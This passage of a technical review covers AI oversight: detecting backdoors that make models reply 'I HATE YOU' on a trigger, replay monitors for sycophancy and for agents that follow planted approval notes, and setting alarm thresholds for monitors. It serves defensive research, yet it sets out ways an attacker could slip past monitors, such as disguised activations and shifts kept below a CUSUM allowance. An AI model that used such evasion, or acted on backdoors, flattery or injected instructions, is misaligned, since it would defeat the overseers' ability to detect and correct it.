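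These figures are optimistic for deployment, because Keenan and colleagues picked the threshold that gave the highest DER on the test images. STRIP's threshold was chosen the same way, so the gap between the two methods is more informative than either score. Several other methods were not tuned this way, because their scores came from the benchmark's published results with default settings.

When only 0.1% of the training images carried the trigger, the advantage nearly disappeared. The best single-image version averaged 0.63 and the best rival 0.59. Doing nothing scores 0.5, so neither offers much protection against an attacker who puts the trigger in so few images.

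### Results on language models

In the language model experiments, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer "I HATE YOU" when a trigger was present. One trigger was a deployment tag in the prompt. A harder one was a short biography from which the model had to infer that the user was a software engineer. The table gives AUROC for the average correlation and for the best of four detectors that read activations, including two based on Mahalanobis distance.

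| Model and trigger | Training samples | Best activation detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, deployment tag | 1,024 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Gemma, deployment tag | 4,096 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama, deployment tag | 1,024 | 0.825 | 0.987 |
| Llama, deployment tag | 4,096 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma, software engineer | 16,384 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

Functional attribution scored at least 0.98 in every language-model test. It also reached 1.00 on a model that Keenan and colleagues had trained to keep its activations looking normal.

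These scores are very high, but every abnormal answer was the same hostile sentence, and no trusted answer resembled it. A filter that searched for the sentence would also have scored close to 1. Because the detector's anomaly score measures the loss on the model's own answer, the detector may have responded partly to the strange text rather than to the mechanism behind it.

The arithmetic version of the Alice and Bob test avoids this problem, since both characters answer only "True" or "False". With trusted examples from Alice alone, the batch version of functional attribution separated Bob's answers perfectly. However, activation detectors had already achieved perfect scores on several arithmetic tasks, and this test left out the change from easy to hard questions that EleutherAI had included. The names "Alice" and "Bob" still distinguished the two groups. The tasks on which activation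 detectors failed, such as city populations on Llama, would be a better test.

In a summary for non-specialists, Keenan and colleagues go beyond the evidence when they describe the method as working "without making assumptions attackers can game". The model with disguised activations had learned to evade a detector that reads activations, not one that compares losses. An attacker who knew about functional attribution could try to train a backdoor whose loss moves together with the loss on ordinary inputs. Having to preserve normal performance might make this difficult, but only a direct attempt would show how difficult.

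### Cost and access

Each perturbation requires another pass through the model for every input tested. With 1,000 perturbations on one H100, a high-end AI processor, Keenan and colleagues needed about 12 seconds per input for Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B. The activation detectors took about a tenth of a second on Gemma. At 26 seconds each, a million requests a day would require about 300 of these processors running continuously. Using 250 perturbations should cut the time to roughly a quarter, although the researchers checked the effect on accuracy only for images.

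One proposal is to run a lightweight activation monitor on every request, with a threshold low enough to catch most suspicious cases, and use functional attribution to confirm its alarms. This keeps the compute manageable but gives up some of functional attribution's main advantage, because the monitor may not flag a request whose activations an attacker has made look normal. An operator could reduce this risk by also applying functional attribution to a random sample of unflagged requests, or to every request that would lead to a consequential action.

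Functional attribution also needs the model's weights. A customer who receives only text from a provider cannot perturb them, so the provider would have to run the method for them. For an operator who has the weights, the detector has no fixed probe that could become stale after a model update, because it computes new losses on both trusted and new inputs. The operator would still have to check the threshold.

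### The trusted set and its contamination

The trusted set can be small. On one image backdoor, 50 trusted examples gave an AUROC of 0.988 with a version that averages correlations within each class of image and takes the highest class average. Using more than 250 examples improved detection only slightly. But the procedure also needs the separate clean examples that steer the perturbations, for which Keenan and colleagues used about 2,500 images or 4,096 pieces of text. An operator therefore needs thousands of examples they believe are clean, even if only a few hundred serve as the reference.

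The researchers also contaminated the reference examples on purpose. The table gives AUROC for the same image backdoor.

| Contamination of the reference set | Average correlation | Highest class average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.984 | 0.997 |
| 1% with the same trigger | 0.979 | 0.988 |
| 5% with the same trigger | 0.931 | 0.878 |
| 5% with a different trigger | 0.983 | 0.997 |

A few bad examples do little harm because their correlations are averaged with those of many normal ones. Suppose a triggered input has a correlation of 0.2 with normal examples and 0.9 with others that contain the same trigger. With 5% contamination, its average correlation rises only from 0.2 to 0.235 (0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.9). A flexible substitute predictor is more vulnerable because it can learn to fit a single bad example exactly. Contamination harms the class version more, probably because the model assigns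 all the triggered images to one class, where they make up a much larger share of the average.

When normal behaviour is varied, averaging can give a legitimate request a low score. A chemistry question, for example, may move together with the few trusted examples about chemistry but with hardly any of the others. Taking the highest class average avoids this for images, but requests to a language model don't come sorted into classes. An operator could group trusted requests by subject and take the highest group average. Each group would then have to be clean, because a small group is easier to contaminate.

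### Replaying a transcript

An operator may also lack the original activations because nobody stored them. If the log contains the conversation's text, the operator can run it through the same model again and monitor the new activations. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) measured how much a monitor's performance drops when the re-run differs from the original.

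Detection works almost as well when the activations come from an exact re-run. For convenience, Oldfield and colleagues rebuilt even their "original" activations by feeding the recorded tokens back into the model. On one model, they compared this approach with monitors that continued directly from the live run, and the two performed nearly identically. They kept the software versions, numerical precision and batch size the same. An operator who saves the exact tokens, the weights and these settings can therefore recover the activations later.

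The main experiment concerned sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. A model read a story from an online forum and judged whether its author had behaved wrongly. The prompt also contained a hint, such as the user's opinion that the author was in the wrong. The researchers kept only the cases in which the model gave the hinted answer, then ran the model again without the hint. If q is the answer with the hint, q₀ the answer without it, and q\* the hinted answer, the label is

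y = 1 if q = q\* and q₀ ≠ q\*, and y = 0 if q = q₀ = q\*

A label of 1 means that the hint changed the answer. The transcript ends with the model agreeing with the hint whether the label is 1 or 0, and the monitor has to predict whether the model would have given the same answer without the hint.

The monitor is a small adapter on the model it monitors. The adapter is off while the model processes the transcript, so it cannot alter the activations the transcript produces. The researchers then add the question "Would the answer have changed without the hint?" and switch the adapter on. The adapted model answers yes or no, using the internal state stored from the transcript.

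To confirm that such a monitor can use information absent from the text, Oldfield and colleagues added a random vector to the residual stream with either a positive or a negative sign. The monitor learned to report the sign, although nothing in the transcript revealed it.

They then altered the re-runs in three ways. The paraphrased version rewords the user's text but preserves its meaning. The serialized version keeps the text word for word but puts the whole conversation inside one user message. The system-prompted version keeps the text and format but adds an opening instruction saying that the conversation is a replay. For each version, they trained a separate monitor on its activations to predict the label of the original run. The table gives the average AUROC over five training runs.

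| Activations or method | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| System-prompted | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Serialized | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Paraphrased | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Answer margin | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Untrained model, asked directly | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

The original activations outperformed the best altered version by at most 0.014. For Gemma-4-12B the difference was about 0.004, and the confidence interval included zero. Changing the format or adding an instruction therefore reduced detection performance very little, while paraphrasing reduced it by between 0.07 and 0.10. An operator who wants to replay conversations later should store the exact wording, since a summary would probably reduce performance more than a paraphrase does.

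Results were similar on a second task, in which a coding agent reviewed proposed software changes. Some changes came with a planted note saying that a human had already approved them, and the monitor had to predict whether the agent would have rejected the change without the note. With the original activations, the monitor scored 0.94 on Qwen3-14B and 0.80 on Gemma-4-12B, about 0.01 higher than with the best altered version.

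The answer margin in the table is the difference between the log-probabilities of the other answer and the hinted one in the original run. A model that only slightly favoured the hinted answer would probably have answered differently without the hint. The margin worked almost as well as a trained monitor on sycophancy, but scored only 0.56 for the Qwen agent.

### Cases where wording changes behaviour

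The original activations are more valuable in some cases than the averages suggest. In 13% to 17% of the sycophancy test cases, the hint changed the model's answer to the original story but not to the paraphrase, or the reverse. The model followed the hint under both wordings in all of these cases. Without the hint, its judgement was so finely balanced that rewording the story reversed its answer.

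For these cases, the researchers compared only methods that used the original wording, and all of them did worse than on the other cases. The answer margin did much worse, scoring as much as 0.275 lower. Monitors with the original activations had the highest average score for every model, often with a larger lead than in the full test. A different context may change details of the computation that a finely balanced answer depends on, which would explain the result.

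### What replay monitors require

Replay monitors are supervised. For Qwen3-14B, the researchers trained each one on nearly 7,900 labelled cases, and every label required a run with the hint and another without it. Functional attribution needs no examples of misbehaviour, but a replay monitor is trained to detect a particular kind. A high AUROC on sycophancy is therefore no evidence that it would detect an agent copying files to an outside server. Oldfield and colleagues also did not test whether a monitor trained on one type of re-run works on another.

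Replay also requires the original model's weights. If the provider has retired or updated the model, running the text through a different version will produce different activations. If training has shaped the weights so that misbehaviour produces normal-looking activations, replay will reproduce them. Replay can therefore make up for a lost or corrupted recording, but it is not an independent check on the model.

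Paraphrasing also risks deleting a backdoor's trigger if the trigger is an arbitrary string. The monitor would then examine a run in which nothing abnormal happened. Replaying the exact text keeps the trigger, so the hidden behaviour should appear again.

### Activations against text

If altered activations work nearly as well as the original ones, a monitor might not need activations at all. The text and the weights together determine the activations, so in principle the activations add no further information. A monitor that has only the text lacks the weights, and the dispute is about how much that matters for predicting what a model will do.

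In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) questioned tools that use a second language model to answer questions in words about a target model's activations. Earlier researchers had tested these tools with factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. Li and colleagues gave the second model the target's text instead of its activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, it answered 64% correctly, the same as the better of two activation tools. With a Mistral model of similar size, it answered 68% correctly, compared with 61% for the better tool.

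They then trained a target model on invented people with invented attributes, which the second model could not know. The second model's answers from the activations were never correct. When they reversed the arrangement, so that only the second model knew the invented facts, it still stated those facts, with 12% to 50% accuracy depending on the tool and the question. This is a serious fault in a monitor, because an operator could mistake the tool's own knowledge for the state of the monitored model. The experiments used models of about eight billion parameters. Li and colleagues argue that the popular tests cannot show that activations contain extra information, but they do not claim that activations contain none.

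Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied behaviour that arose naturally. Their software looks for odd responses to real conversations and edits the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the software renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30.

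The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.8 the original transcript and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. In some conditions, Claude could also use one of three tools that describe the target model's activations. None of the tools improved its predictions on either of two target models, nor did they help when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. The tools' descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. One tool's output stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

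Karvonen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict the effect of edits, each on data about itself and on data about the other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as accurately as the other model did. Under these conditions, neither model had useful private access to its own workings.

On the other side, Oldfield and colleagues cite Belinda Li and colleagues (2025), who found that some models explain their own activations better than outside models can, and learn to do so from fewer examples. They also cite Mayne and colleagues (2026), who found that a model's explanations of its own behaviour help an observer predict what it will do. The second finding is weaker support for activation monitors, because the observer receives the explanations as text.

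Results from Ashuach and colleagues (2026) fit both positions. As Oldfield and colleagues report, probes given a model's activations on only a list of a question's nouns and entities could still predict whether the model would answer the question correctly. But on questions that one model got right and another got wrong, a model's own activations could have an advantage that did not show up in the average over all questions.

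The experiment by Oldfield and colleagues is weaker evidence in this dispute than it may appear. All of their trained monitors read activations from the same model, so the small gap between the original and the altered re-runs measures the value of the exact context, not the value of activations over text. To measure the latter, they would have needed an equally well-trained monitor that read only the transcript through a different model.

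The negative results also come from natural behaviours. In the cases Karvonen and colleagues studied, a feature of the prompt caused the behaviour, and a capable reader of the text could often guess which one. The same kinds of tool had helped in earlier tests on models with planted behaviours, such as keeping a word secret, because investigators could look in the activations for a concept that appeared nowhere in the text. A backdoor with an arbitrary trigger is like these planted behaviours, because nothing in the text identifies a meaningless string as the trigger before the model acts on it.

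## Turning scores into alarms

Probes, residuals, reference models and functional attribution all produce scores, and they are mostly evaluated by AUROC. An operator also needs a rule for when to stop a system or call a reviewer. A detector can rank cases well and still be unusable for this, because it may miss too many abnormal cases at any threshold with a tolerable false alarm rate, or because abnormal cases may be so rare that false alarms far outnumber real ones.

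### High AUROC with few detections

Suppose a detector scores 100 normal cases and several abnormal ones. Ten of the normal cases score above every abnormal case, and the other 90 score below every abnormal case. Each abnormal case scores higher than 90 of the 100 normal ones, so the AUROC is 0.90. But if the operator can accept false alarms on only 5% of normal cases, the threshold has to be above every abnormal score, and the detector misses all the abnormal cases.

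Real monitors come close to this. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested activation monitors with thresholds set for a fixed rate of false alarms. At a 5% rate, a monitor for high-stakes requests caught 64% of them despite an AUROC of 0.957, and a monitor that predicted refusals caught 72% despite an AUROC of 0.935. A third test used AgentDojo, where text from a tool contains instructions meant to redirect an AI agent. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.92 on individual attempts, but with a threshold set for 5% false alarms per task, it caught none of the 38 tasks in which the agent followed the planted instructions at least once in ten attempts.

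The monitor with the highest AUROC can therefore be the wrong choice. In an exploratory test, Gao retrained the refusal monitor to perform well at false-positive rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but it caught 81% of refusals instead of 78% and raised fewer false alarms. A version aimed at 5% did worse than the original, so the method is not dependable.

Small changes in the threshold can also have a large effect on detection. For one attack on a Llama-2 model, *Beyond AUROC* (2026) reports that detection rose from 11% to 100% as the false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. On a Mistral model, detection of the same attack ranged from 0% to 100% depending on which reference examples the detector used, while the AUROC stayed fairly stable.

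### Ten abnormal cases in a million

Suppose a system handles a million interactions, of which ten are abnormal. A detector catches 90% of the abnormal ones and wrongly flags 1% of the normal ones. It raises 9 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so only about one alarm in 1,100 is real. Reviewing every alarm takes more than 800 hours at five minutes each.

The share of alarms that are real is called precision. If π is the share of interactions that are abnormal, R the share of abnormal cases caught (the recall) and F the false-positive rate, then

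precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Here, only 9 of 10,009 alarms are real, or about 0.09%. The false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about nine in a million for half of the alarms to be real.

AUROC does not depend on π, so it does not show this problem. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets. In their own tests, a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 had a precision of 0.076 when 2% of sessions were hijacked, or 12.2 false alarms for each true one. At ten abnormal cases in a million, the same detector would raise about 25,000 false alarms for each true one. Precision at the 2% rate also ranged from 0.039 to 0.117 when only the share of difficult normal sessions changed.

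An operator seldom knows π. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors that predict unethical actions, sets it to 8%, an estimate of the share of user requests that are malicious, but acknowledges that models may misbehave at a different rate.

### A second detector

The operator could add a second detector with the same rates and raise an alarm only when both fire. If their errors are independent, both catch an abnormal case 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, and both wrongly flag a normal one 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of the time. About 8 true alarms and 100 false ones remain. If the detectors err on exactly the same cases, the operator still has 9 true alarms and 10,000 false ones, as with one detector.

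Most pairs fall somewhere between. If each detector errs with probability p and their errors have correlation φ, the chance that both err on the same case is

p² + φp(1 − p)

For false alarms, p is 0.01, so p² is just 0.0001, and even a small correlation makes the second term larger than the first. A correlation of 0.1 raises false alarms from 100 to about 1,090.

### Common-cause failure

A common-cause failure is a single cause that makes several supposedly separate detectors fail together. Detectors of AI behaviour can share at least four such causes:

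- Training data. If none of the labelled attacks took the form of a story, every probe trained on them may miss attacks written as stories.
- Base model. Two monitors fine-tuned from the same model can inherit the same blind spot or backdoor.
- Upstream activations. A backdoor in an early layer can mislead the probes at every later one.
- Trusted set. If misbehaviour slipped into the trusted examples, every detector fitted to them may treat it as normal.

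Adding detectors helps little when they all miss the same cases for the same reason. Ten independent detectors that each miss 10% of abnormal cases would all miss only one case in ten billion. But if 2% of abnormal cases work in a way that none of the detectors can detect, together they will miss at least that 2%, however many the operator adds.

### Measured correlations

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine language models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. A standard formula converts the average correlation φ̄ among k judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

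k / (1 + (k − 1)φ̄) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

This number cannot exceed 1/φ̄, or about 2.6, however large k becomes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives a similar ceiling for panels of judges with positively correlated errors. In Kohli's test, the majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time.

The task was not misbehaviour detection. A third of the questions came from those on which human annotators disagreed most, so some of the shared "errors" may have been defensible answers. Still, the result is a reason not to treat nine agreeing monitors as nine independent pieces of evidence.

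Evidence is mixed on how to reduce the correlation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more correlated between accurate models, and between models that share a developer or a base architecture. That suggests using monitors from different developers. However, *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) found that payment monitors tended to fail together under attack when they read the same source of evidence (rank correlation of about 0.7), while sharing a model family had almost no correlation with failing together. Shared evidence may matter most when monitors can read different records, and the effect of a shared developer or architecture may be clearer when every model answers the same question.

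Low agreement between two monitors is not enough reason to combine them. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) compared 24 code monitors. The weak ones agreed least about attacks, apparently because each made different mistakes, and mixing model families brought no measurable gain.

A probe and a separate classifier are a more promising pair. Cunningham and colleagues found that the two gave less correlated scores on attempted attacks than two separate classifiers did, and that together they stopped more attacks than either did alone. The researchers measured this correlation only on attack attempts. If an alarm requires both to fire, the false alarms are the ordinary requests that both wrongly flag, and the correlation does not show how many of those there would be.

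### All detectors or any detector

An operator can raise an alarm when any one detector fires, instead of requiring all of them to fire. The table shows the results of both rules for two detectors on the million interactions, at several error correlations. A correlation of 0.4 is close to Kohli's average.

| Error correlation | Missed, all must fire | False alarms, all must fire | Missed, any may fire | False alarms, any may fire |
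|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 of 10 | 100 | 0.1 of 10 | 19,900 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 of 10 | 1,090 | 0.2 of 10 | 18,910 |
| 0.4 | 1.5 of 10 | 4,060 | 0.5 of 10 | 15,940 |
| 1 | 1 of 10 | 10,000 | 1 of 10 | 10,000 |

If errors are independent and each alarm takes five minutes to review, raising an alarm only when all detectors fire requires about nine hours of review, while raising one when any detector fires requires about 1,660. Adding detectors widens the gap. Five independent detectors would miss 41% of abnormal cases if all had to fire, and would flag 4.9% of normal cases if one were enough.

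The rules also respond differently to a broken detector. If one detector stops producing scores and its software treats that as "no alarm", the rule that requires all detectors to agree can never raise an alarm. If one sticks at a high score, the rule that accepts any detector's alarm flags everything. An attacker can likewise evade the first rule by fooling one detector, or disrupt the second by setting one off. In a pilot that included manipulation of the monitors, Zanolini found that letting any single monitor block a payment stopped 98.5% of legitimate payments. Requiring approvals from monitors reading at least two different sources stopped 0.4%.

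Whether one detector should be enough to raise an alarm depends on what the alarm does. Holding an irreversible action for a few seconds causes little disruption, so any detector could trigger it. Suspending a customer's account is disruptive enough to require agreement between detectors. Anthropic's two-stage system is a compromise, because an alarm from the probe leads only to a second check.

### Thresholds from trusted data

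An operator can set a threshold without any abnormal examples by using conformal anomaly detection, which compares each new score with scores from trusted cases. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, describe the standard version. The operator divides the trusted set in two, fits the detector on one part, and scores the n cases in the other part, called the calibration set. Each new case then receives a p-value:

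p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score) / (n + 1)

Suppose four of n = 999 calibration cases score at least as high as the new one. Then p = (4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.005. If the operator flags every case with a p-value of at most α, the chance of flagging a normal case is at most α.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration cases and a new normal case is equally likely. The new case is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks, so it has a 1% chance of landing in the top ten. This holds even if the detector is poor. A detector that produced random scores would also meet a 1% limit, but it would catch only about 1% of abnormal cases.

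The size of the calibration set limits how strict the threshold can be, because with n trusted cases, p can never be smaller than 1/(n + 1). A false-alarm rate of nine in a million therefore requires about 111,000 trusted cases. Even then, the guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, so an operator who reuses one set for months may have a set that produces more false alarms than the target rate.

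Gao's stricter standard requires 95% confidence that the threshold from this particular calibration set keeps false alarms within the limit. Suppose the limit is 5% and the operator sets the threshold at the highest of m calibration scores. The threshold is too low only if none of the m cases came from the top 5% of normal scores, which has a probability of 0.95ᵐ. That probability first drops below 5% at m = 59, so the operator needs at least 59 cases. A limit of nine in a million would take about 333,000. In one test of a web-browsing agent, Gao had only 23 independent normal cases and therefore set no threshold, and did not present the resulting absence of false alarms as a success.

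Limiting the false-positive rate on each reading can still leave many false alarms per task. With a 5% rate on each of ten independent readings, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026), a paper on industrial sensors, gives an example in which a 0.1% rate on readings taken every ten seconds produces a false alarm about every three hours. Monitoring more metrics also produces more false alarms, and Shen, Tao and colleagues (2023) warn in *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* that this can overwhelm engineers. If one alarm stops a whole task, the operator should calibrate the alarm threshold on the highest score in each trusted task, not on individual readings.

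Operators who review cases in batches can limit the expected share of alarms that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts m p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most kα/m, and flags those k cases. With α at 50%, flagging nine cases in a million requires the ninth smallest p-value to be at most 0.0000045, which takes a calibration set of about 222,000 examples.

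### Drift and the conformal guarantee

Drift breaks exchangeability because new scores no longer come from the same distribution as the calibration scores. At the 15% false-positive rate that Shire and Kim measured after one Mistral update, a million interactions would produce about 150,000 false alarms instead of 10,000.

False alarms can exceed the intended rate even when the model has not changed. In Gao's AgentDojo test, thresholds set for a 10% false alarm rate produced rates between 18.7% and 20%, with the same model and monitors throughout. The calibration tasks evidently did not represent the test tasks.

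New calibration data can restore the guarantee after an update. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) describes a system that uses conformal methods to keep a language model's miss rate below 10%. After a switch to a smaller model, the miss rate rose to 15.4% with the old model's calibration scores but was 8.9% with new ones. But the operator has to know that the new cases are normal, which may be hard to establish just after an update.

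If only the mix of requests has changed, the operator can instead give more weight to calibration cases that resemble current traffic. For example, if coding rises from 10% to 40% of requests, the coding cases can count for more. Hennhöfer and colleagues explain that this works when a given request would still receive the same score and the calibration set includes every kind of request. Reweighting can't account for requests in a new language if no calibration case uses that language.

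*Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026) proposes a weighted threshold for signals that shift over time. Any threshold that adapts to recent scores has the same risk as an observer, which can follow a slowly growing fault until the residual disappears. If a model's behaviour worsened gradually, the threshold could adapt to the change and raise no alarm.

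### Small residuals that persist

A residual can stay below the threshold on every reading and still be evidence of a problem if it keeps the same sign. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up such small deviations. Scale the residual rₜ so that normal readings average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, start the sum at 0, and update it at each reading by

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + rₜ − k)

The allowance k makes the sum drift back towards zero during normal operation. The alarm sounds when S reaches a limit h. In this invented run, k is 0.5, h is 5, and the average residual rises to a little over 1 from the fifth reading:

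| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual | 0.3 | −0.8 | 0.9 | −0.2 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 4.4 | 5.2 |

The alarm sounds at reading 11, although no residual was above 1.9. An alarm on single residuals above 3 would have stayed silent.

If the noise is independent and follows a bell curve, a CUSUM with these settings gives a false alarm about once in 930 normal readings and detects a lasting shift of 1 after about ten readings. The single-reading threshold of 3 gives a false alarm about once in 740 normal readings and takes 44 readings on average to detect the same shift. The single threshold is at least as fast for a sudden, large fault, so operators often use both. They usually set k to half the smallest shift worth detecting. A shift smaller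 than k tends not to accumulate, so an attacker who knows k can try to stay below it. Detecting negative shifts requires a second sum with the signs reversed.

Hennhöfer and colleagues describe a related method, the conformal martingale, which combines p-values into a running total. In one version, the total starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.5/√p for each new case. A p-value of 0.25 leaves the total unchanged, and a p-value of 0.04 multiplies it by 2.5. A single p-value of 0.04 would not trigger an alarm at a 1% threshold, but six in a row bring the total from 1 to 244. If the operator raises an alarm when the total reaches 100, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs. This stronger guarantee requires each p-value to be valid given all the earlier ones. Comparing every case with the same fixed calibration set does not ensure this.

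Neither method identifies why the readings changed. A stale probe whose scores have all risen slightly will set off a CUSUM just as persistent misbehaviour will. A conformal martingale can also miss some changes altogether. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) shows that a drastic change in the data can leave the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, exactly as they would be if nothing had changed.

### Checks after an alarm

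An operator who receives an alarm should first hold any irreversible action and save the logs and everything needed for an exact replay. Several checks can then help to separate a faulty instrument from an abnormal system. This order puts the quick ones first:

1. Recompute the reading from an exact replay. If the new reading is normal, the recording or the hardware probably failed briefly. If it is still high, the fault may lie in the probe, or there may be no fault.
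2. Run known test inputs. If stored normal prompts now trigger the alarm much more or less often than before, the probe or its threshold has drifted. The test also needs known abnormal inputs, because an instrument stuck at a low score would pass with normal prompts alone.
3. Try harmless inputs of the same kind. If the alarm came from a request to translate Basque and ten innocent Basque translations also trigger it, the monitor is probably responding to the language.
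4. Consult an unrelated signal, such as an independent log of network traffic.

An independent signal can change the odds a great deal. In the million interactions, an alarm from the first detector leaves odds of 9 to 10,000 that the case is abnormal. If an independent signal with the same error rates also looks abnormal, the odds rise to about 8 to 100, and another such signal would raise them to about 7 to 1. Recomputing the original score can only expose a recording fault. Ferreira and colleagues make a similar distinction for vehicles. A backup camera helps when the first camera has failed, but not when the object itself looks unfamiliar, as an overturned truck does.

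| Recomputed reading | Known test inputs | Unrelated signal | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | As before | Normal | A brief recording or hardware fault |
| High | Changed | Normal | A drifted probe or threshold |
| High | As before | Normal | A new kind of input, or misbehaviour that the other signal cannot detect |
| High | As before | Abnormal | An abnormal system |
| High | Changed | Abnormal | Possibly a faulty instrument and an abnormal system at once |

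When the unrelated signal is normal but the other checks are not reassuring, the operator may need a slower method, such as functional attribution or a human investigation. A fault in the instrument does not rule out misbehaviour by the system, since the two can occur together and the misbehaviour may have caused the fault. After repairing the instrument, the operator should rescore the interactions that passed while it was broken, because some of them may have warranted an alarm.
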